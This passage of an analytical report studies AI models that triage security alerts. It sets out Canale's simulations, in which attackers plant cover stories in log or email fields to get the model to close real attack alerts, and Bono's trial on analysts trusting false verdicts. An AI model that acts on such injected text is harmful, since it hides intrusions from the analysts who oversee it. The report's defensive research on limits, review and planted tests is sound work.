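Canale used detectors that bypass the model and set fixed limits on which alerts the model may close. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts. The system combines the other signals into a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person, device or service. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more also go to an analyst without passing through the model. The model judges the rest, but the system closes an alert only if the model classifies it as benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

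A signal with weight *w* changes an existing risk *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). Two signals that weigh 0.7 each therefore produce a risk of 0.91 if they arrive close together, which is high enough that the model no longer makes the decision. Risk also spreads between linked identities, so evidence from a hijacked laptop, for example, raises the risk of the account that used it.

He ran the system on three simulated two-day periods containing 209 attacks after the warm-up. The detection software found 127 of them. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdicts. Whether the other 25 did depended on those verdicts, so the choice of model matters for these attacks.

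| Model that judges the remaining alerts | Attacks lost, of the 25 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Small open model, one round of training | 15 | 2.2 |
| The same model, two rounds | 0 | 10.2 |

Gemini 4 removed two-thirds of the false alarms without hiding any attacks. After one round of training, the small model hid 15 of the 127 detected attacks, so analysts still saw 112. Even a model that called every alert benign could have hidden at most 25 attacks.

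The confidence limit didn't help with the small model, which stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer. Its training examples had all contained that number. The attacker can also influence a stated confidence, because the model produces it after reading the attacker's text. The risk score has an advantage here because the model doesn't produce it.

Attackers might still manipulate the score by repeatedly setting off a rule with harmless activity, which would weaken its signal for the real attack. The system divides the signals from a rule that fires *f* times a day by 1 + *f*/10, so 90 firings a day reduce them to a tenth of their strength. Canale didn't test this attack, but he measured a similar effect without an attacker. When staff installed 300 new programs a day, detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5% in one version of the system.

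The fixed limits worked less well when simpler detection software supplied the alerts. Similar limits on flash-lite then exposed only six of the 17 attacks it would otherwise have hidden. They reduced the adaptive attacker's success within eight attempts from 56% to 30%, and Gemini 4's failures within four attempts from 17% to 8%. Better detection produced the largest improvement. In one of the simulated periods, analysts using Gemini 4 received 37% of all attacks with the simpler software and 67% with the better software, with the same number of false alarms.

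### Why several alerts per attack helped

Gemini 4 mistakenly closed 109 alerts that showed it events from real attacks, but it lost no attacks because each one had another alert that stayed open. An intruder who uses a stolen account to start a program on a server may trigger separate alerts for the account, the server and the program, and the model has to close all of them to hide the attack.

More alerts help most when some of them contain no attacker-controlled text, and less when the same cover story appears in every one. When Canale ran his adaptive attacker against the complete system, only eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model had any field the attacker could write to. The attacker targeted seven of these, with four rounds of attempts on each. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but both attacks had another alert that the attacker couldn't write to, so all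 seven stayed visible.

The eighth attack had a single alert. Gemini 4 had kept it open in the main run, but closed it when Canale submitted it again, before the attacker had added anything. The zero in the table is therefore partly luck. Seven failures are also too few to show that the system is safe, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 35%. The attacker saw only the verdict on one alert per attack, and an attacker who saw every verdict might do better.

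The extra alerts add to analysts' work. Canale's system gave them an average of 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 1.2 for conventional rules. He suggests reducing the reading by merging related alerts into one incident. But if the model then gave one verdict for the whole incident, a single mistake could hide every alert in it. It would be safer to merge the alerts for the analyst but keep the incident open as long as any of them is open.

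### Workload saved and attacks exposed

Canale's figures let readers compare three levels of authority for Gemini 4. An attack counts as exposed if the model could hide it by closing alerts.

| Authority | Detected attacks exposed | Attacks lost | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 of 127 | 0 | 17.8 |
| May close alerts within the fixed limits | 25 of 127 | 0 | 5.8 |
| May close any alert | 127 of 127 | 4 | 3.3 |

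Compared with using no model, giving the model limited authority removes 12 false alarms a day, but a deceived model could then hide 25 attacks, or about two for each daily false alarm removed. Full authority removes only 2.5 more false alarms a day, and a deceived model could hide another 102 attacks, or about 41 for each additional daily false alarm removed. A SOC that wants to save work should therefore start by handing over the alerts where the detection software is least certain, and has little reason to hand over the rest.

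The total workload fell much less than the false alarms did. Analysts received 23% fewer alerts with the model, 123.8 a day instead of 161.6. Of the 170 alerts that Gemini 4 closed, 109 showed events from real attacks, so most of the reduction came from mistakes that happened to be harmless. The simulation contains far more attacks than a real company would face, so both figures are hard to apply outside it.

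Suppose instead that a company's software detects one attack a month, and that the share of exposed attacks and the number of false alarms stay the same. One attack in five would depend on the model, or about one every five months. In that time, the model would remove about 1,800 false alarms. At 30 minutes each, that would save 900 hours of work for each attack that a deceived model could hide. Many SOCs would accept that risk, particularly if they now leave alerts unread, but a company might not if a single missed attack could ruin it.

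### Fresh data and unfamiliar attacks

Canale fixed the design and then generated three new two-day periods of data. The detection software found 128 of 216 attacks, and Gemini 4 hid four of those 128. False alarms fell from 20.0 to 5.8 a day. The earlier finding that no attacks were lost therefore didn't hold on new data, but four in 128 is a far smaller share than the 12 in 39 that Gemini 4 lost in the earlier test without fixed limits.

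The detection software missed many more attacks than the model hid. It missed 88 in the new periods and 82 in the original ones, most of them of types its rules had not been tuned for. In the original periods, it found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types its rules had been tuned for, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the others. Gemini 4 hid none of those 14, and no limit on its authority could have helped with the remaining 67, because the software never raised alerts for them.

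Some of these attacks copied large amounts of data and left traces in only one log. Canale later added detectors that compare the volume of data a person or service reads with the usual volume for that hour. On the original three periods, the detectors raised the share of attacks found from 61% to 69% without adding false alarms. He wrote them after seeing which attacks the system missed, so the gain would probably be smaller on attacks that nobody anticipated.

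## Does human review catch what the model wrongly dismisses?

Human review can catch a wrongly closed alert only if someone looks at the alerts the model closed, and in some common arrangements nobody does. When analysts do look, the model's verdict influences them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by Microsoft in which analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict.

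### Four kinds of review

A SOC that lets a model close alerts can still say that people review its work, because the phrase covers at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What a person looks at | Can it reveal a wrongful closure? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every closure | Each alert the model wants to close | Yes |
| Sampling closures | A random share of closed alerts, usually afterwards | Yes, if the alert is in the sample |
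| Reviewing escalations | Only the alerts the model left open | No |
| Approving high-impact actions | Requests to disable an account, isolate a machine and so on | Only if the SOC treats closing an alert as high-impact |

Analysts who review only escalations can't find a wrongful closure, however careful they are. If the story about a phishing exercise in the clerk's invoice email leads the model to close the alert, the email never enters their queue. Bono calls this arrangement the "resolve-benign" protocol and writes that Microsoft's phishing agent used it at the time of his trial.

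Suppose the model flags 80% of phishing emails, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and analysts confirm 88% of those, as they did in his trial. Together they recognise 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, of the phishing emails. The analysts can correct the model's false alarms, but they can't recover the 20% of phishing emails it dismissed. Analysts working without the agent recognised 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the loss at 4 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and concludes that using the agent doesn't reduce protection. But the trial had just over 50 people in each of its two groups, so a real loss could have gone undetected.

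Requiring human approval only for high-impact actions leaves a similar gap. According to the SANS and AWS guidance that Pogorelec summarises, high-impact actions should go to a person however confident the model is, while low-impact actions with high confidence can run unattended. Closing an alert about a real attack may do serious harm, yet closure looks low-impact because it changes nothing on the network and an analyst can reopen the alert. A SOC that follows this guidance should therefore decide which closures count as high-impact, such as those that involve an administrator's account.

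### Checking every closure

Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open its explanations. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with the suspicious ones first, but didn't know an agent was involved.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. For one malicious email in each queue, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached the explanation for a similar harmless email. For example, he paired a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

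| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Analyst recognised the attack | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", false | Analyst raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Analyst cleared the email | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", false | Analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. The agent's correct "not malicious" verdicts spared analysts many false alarms, but its incorrect ones led them to miss attacks. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so they had good reason to look for attacks. However, their pay also depended on speed, as a busy SOC's performance does. Bono had told them that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which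 was true of their queue.

Part of the effect may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the agent saw the flagged emails first and may have relaxed once they reached the rest, while the control group saw all 25 in random order. Bono could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts by using the group that had the agent's order without its verdicts, but he doesn't report how often that group missed these attacks.

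Bono concludes that there is little benefit in having analysts read what the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with it. His own figures suggest a larger benefit. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent flags 96 of the 120 along with 24 harmless ones. It closes the other 880, including 24 attacks. The table applies the trial's error rates and reading times to those 880 emails. (Bono labels the times as seconds, but they add up only as minutes.)

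| What analysts do with the 880 closures | Hours of work | Attacks recovered, of 24 | New false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read them with the verdict visible | 27 | 13 | 120 |
| Read them without the verdict | 35 | 20 | 300 |

Reading the closures with the verdict visible takes about two hours for each attack recovered, plus the time to handle false alarms. Many SOCs couldn't spare that time, but some would consider it worthwhile. This estimate holds only if attackers haven't targeted the agent. If they have, the closures would contain more attacks, and reading them would be more valuable.

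### What a sample can find

Checking a sample takes less work than checking every alert. Tevet (2025) writes in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* that the vendor's analysts check a random 5% of all the alerts its AI processes. PwC, which sells software for reviewing tickets, says SOCs usually sample about 10%. Peters and Hencinski (2021) reviewed 20 of about 500 alerts a day, or 4%, at the security company Expel.

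If a SOC checks a random share *s* of its closures, each closed alert is left out with probability 1 − *s*, so an attack with *k* closed alerts has at least one checked with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. The reviewer also has to recognise the attack. The last row of the table assumes that reviewers miss 46% of the attacks they look at, as in Bono's trial.

| Share of closures checked | Attack with 1 closed alert | With 5 closed alerts | With 10 closed alerts |
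|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 18% | 34% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 5%, and reviewers miss 46% | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The last row slightly overstates the chance of discovery if an attacker uses the same cover story in every alert. A reviewer who believes the story in one alert will probably believe it in the next, so sampling several alerts may be no better than sampling one. In the worst case, the chance of discovery for ten alerts is 0.54 × 40%, or 22%. Discovery may also come too late, because the process Tevet describes is weekly and an intruder can do a great deal of damage in a week.

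Random sampling is better at estimating how often common errors occur than at finding a rare attack. Peters and Hencinski took their method from factory quality control, where inspectors use it to check whether a batch contains too many defects. Suppose a SOC closes 1,000 alerts a day, checks 50 of them and finds no errors for a week. After those 350 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, or eight or nine wrongful closures a day.

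*AI Analyses in the SOC* describes how the SOC provider InfoGuard adjusts how closely it checks AI analyses based on their measured quality. InfoGuard also weights errors by seriousness, so a safety-related error counts for more than several procedural ones. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but it could backfire if an attacker's cover story also deceives the reviewers, because measured quality would stay high and the SOC might check even less.

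A SOC can catch more wrongful closures with the same effort by checking some closures more often than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 closures depend on a reassuring claim that nobody has verified, such as a maintenance note in a log field. If analysts spend 40 of their 50 checks on these, each has a 40% chance of being checked instead of 5%. The other ten checks should stay random, because some deceptive alerts won't fit the pattern. When a reviewer finds a wrongful closure, the SOC can search the other closed alerts for the same sender or wording to find the rest of the attack.

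### When approval becomes routine

Researchers studied automation bias long before language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites work in aviation and task monitoring in which people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. The report adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

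Some of the later evidence on automation bias comes from people with little stake in the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found a much weaker effect or none. That finding may not apply to SOCs, because Bono's participants were professional analysts paid to do a familiar task, and the effect on them was large.

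Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, above invented facts and data leaks. The practitioners blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and the model's ability to give coherent reasons for wrong answers. They also said that analysts feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with a machine.

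One SOC manager said that after a model works well for a while, people "skip the review, because it's easier", and eventually the model makes decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. These are opinions and recollections, and the researchers themselves had put over-reliance on the list, so the interviews show how review might decline but don't measure how often it does.

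Alert fatigue makes human review less likely to catch a wrong dismissal, because an analyst who has approved 200 correct closures has learned to expect the next one to be correct too. If one closure in 1,000 hides an attack, an analyst who checks 100 a day will see one about every two weeks.

### Analysts in working SOCs

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed field study, and comes from the university SOC where researchers had earlier timed their own agent. Between late April and the end of July, six experienced student analysts used a later version of the agent on 108 real tickets. The agent could only read data and draft a report, so an analyst decided every case.

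The analysts filed 35 of the agent's drafts word for word, used part of the text from 63 and discarded 10. They sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 tickets. Banstola and colleagues argue that the analysts didn't trust the agent blindly, because they often changed its verdicts and caught several mistakes. In one case, an analyst asked the agent where a suspicious web address came from and discovered that the agent had invented it.

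To correct a wrongful closure, an analyst has to make the verdict more severe. The published counts imply that the analysts did so for only two verdicts, both of them "uncertain", and made 34 milder. They left all 38 "benign" verdicts unchanged. The agent may have been right all 38 times, or the analysts may have overlooked some attacks. The study can't show which, because no independent analyst repeated the investigations. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have picked ones they expected to be easy.

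Many of the analysts' corrections relied on local knowledge. In 15 of the "uncertain" cases that they closed as harmless, someone on the network had used a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often use these tunnels. They were probably right, but an intruder who used one might also have been taken for a student.

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied a different use of models, in which 45 analysts at the security company eSentire could ask GPT-4 questions in a separate chat window over ten months. Of their 3,090 queries, 31% were about commands, typically what a given command does, and 22% asked it to write or improve text. The analysts mostly wanted explanations and made the decisions themselves. Singh and colleagues didn't assess whether the answers were correct or whether they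 improved the analysts' decisions.

None of these studies tests whether analysts in a working SOC notice an alert that a model dismissed because of injected text. In Bono's study, the researcher supplied the false verdicts, and the two field studies planted no errors. There is also little evidence on how to present a model's verdict. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls empirical studies of how trust signals affect analysts' escalation decisions "scant", and Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment with junior and senior analysts under time pressure as future work.

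### When the reviewer reads the attacker's version

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a wrongly dismissed alert if they read only the model's summary. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, forged log endings spoiled almost every summary, and a reviewer who saw only those summaries would have had little reason to object. A second reviewer doesn't help if both read the same summary.

In the clerk's case, the summary would contain only correct facts and a plausible explanation. To find the error, the reviewer has to notice that only the email mentions a phishing exercise and then check the IT department's schedule, but a tidy summary with an approval button beside it doesn't encourage them to do either.

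Leaving the decision to a human doesn't prevent this. An analyst who asks a model what a command does may get an answer distorted by the attacker's comments, as in Sygnia's PowerShell case, and then make a decision based on a false description.

PwC offers an AI agent that reviews every closed ticket instead of a sample. This would cover the tickets that sampling misses, but if the agent processes the same injected text, the false explanation that led the triage model to dismiss an alert may also lead the agent to approve the dismissal.

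### Making review informative

A simple improvement is to show analysts the evidence first and reveal the model's verdict only after they have recorded their own. Bono's control group suggests this could help: analysts who saw no verdict recognised 83% of the attacks that the false verdicts concealed from the others, though they also raised far more false alarms. Earlier research cited by Singh and colleagues found that delaying an AI's answer can reduce over-reliance but may also make people ignore good advice. A SOC could therefore delay the verdict for the closures that matter most and show it immediately for the rest.

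The evidence should include everything the model read, including text the recipient couldn't see. A review screen can show white text in black, enlarge tiny letters and mark invisible characters. An analyst who opens the invoice email would then find the paragraph about the phishing exercise below the signature, and would probably be suspicious that it had been hidden.

The screen should also show the source of each claim. For the invoice email, it might show that the domain's age comes from a registration service, that the exercise is mentioned only in the email body, and that the IT schedule lists no such exercise. Ordinary software has to add these labels, because a model could repeat the attacker's claim about where a statement came from.

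Analysts at the university SOC distrusted lookup results that the agent reported in words, so the researchers had ordinary software take screenshots of the original pages. Analysts kept at least some of these screenshots in 95 of the next 105 tickets. The agent's share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, although the researchers also changed the report layout during that time.

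A screenshot proves that the model didn't invent a result, but it doesn't prove that the content is true, because a false user name in the log looks just as authentic as a real one. The study measured whether analysts used the reports, but not whether the screenshots helped them find errors. Some practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that models can give sound reasoning for wrong answers, so a more convincing report could make a mistake harder to spot.

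A SOC can test whether its reviewers notice wrongful closures by planting known attacks among the closed alerts. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The SOC takes a real or simulated attack, attaches a "false positive" verdict with a plausible explanation, and records whether the reviewer objects. Some test alerts should contain cover stories, such as fake maintenance notes, because these may fool reviewers who would recognise a crude injected command. The SOC also needs a way to cancel a test before anyone isolates a machine because of it.

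Two planted alerts per working day would give 60 results in six weeks. If reviewers missed 12 of them, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If they missed none, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The tests must stay rare and look like ordinary alerts, because reviewers who expect frequent tests will be more alert. Bono's trial may have had this problem, since a fifth of the emails in each queue were malicious, compared with about 12% in the original collection.

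### The case for closing alerts automatically

The alternative to automatic closure is review by analysts, who in many SOCs leave a large share of alerts unread. Some SOCs also disable detection rules, which leaves no alert to review. IT-Online reports that 40% of respondents to a Prophet Security survey said their organisations had done this, or considered it, because they lacked the staff to investigate the alerts.

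People also miss attacks and can be deceived. Bono's control group, which worked without AI, missed about a fifth of the malicious emails and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, a study of 58 non-experts by Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), participants who worked with a language model raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions.

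Automatic closure brings more attacks to analysts' attention if the model leaves open a larger share of real attack alerts than analysts would read without it. This assumes that analysts read everything the model leaves open, and just as carefully. In a SOC that investigates 37% of its alerts, as in Crogl's survey, the model could wrongly close up to 63% of the attack alerts before analysts saw fewer attacks than they would without it. In a SOC that investigates 72%, the average in Prophet's survey, the limit is 28%.

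In Canale's test without fixed limits, Gemini 4 closed 29% of the attack cases, counting both those it closed unaided and those where the attacker succeeded on the first attempt. On these figures, automatic closure would clearly help the SOC that reads 37%, make almost no difference to the one that reads 72%, and hurt one that reads nearly everything.

The comparison makes the model look better than it is, because analysts usually start with the most severe alerts and so probably read a larger share of the real attacks than of all alerts. Attackers can also deliberately lower *m*. But the argument still shows that a SOC can't reject automatic closure merely because the model sometimes dismisses a real attack.

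An experiment could settle the question for a particular SOC. Researchers would randomly assign comparable days or shifts to three arrangements with the same number of analyst hours. In the first, analysts work without a model and leave unread any alerts they don't get to. In the second, the model closes some alerts automatically, and analysts read the rest and a sample of the closed ones. In the third, analysts must approve every closure the model proposes. The researchers would plant the same attacks in all three, some with no injected text and others with injected text that gives an innocent explanation for the activity, which an attacker had refined against a copy of the model.

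The main result would be the share of planted attacks that an analyst recognises in time to stop them. An attack in an unread alert would count as missed, just like one the model closed. The researchers should also count false alarms, since a team could recognise every attack by escalating everything. About 200 planted attacks per arrangement would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 20% one. At two a day, a single SOC would need about 100 working days per arrangement. A large security provider with many customers could finish much sooner.
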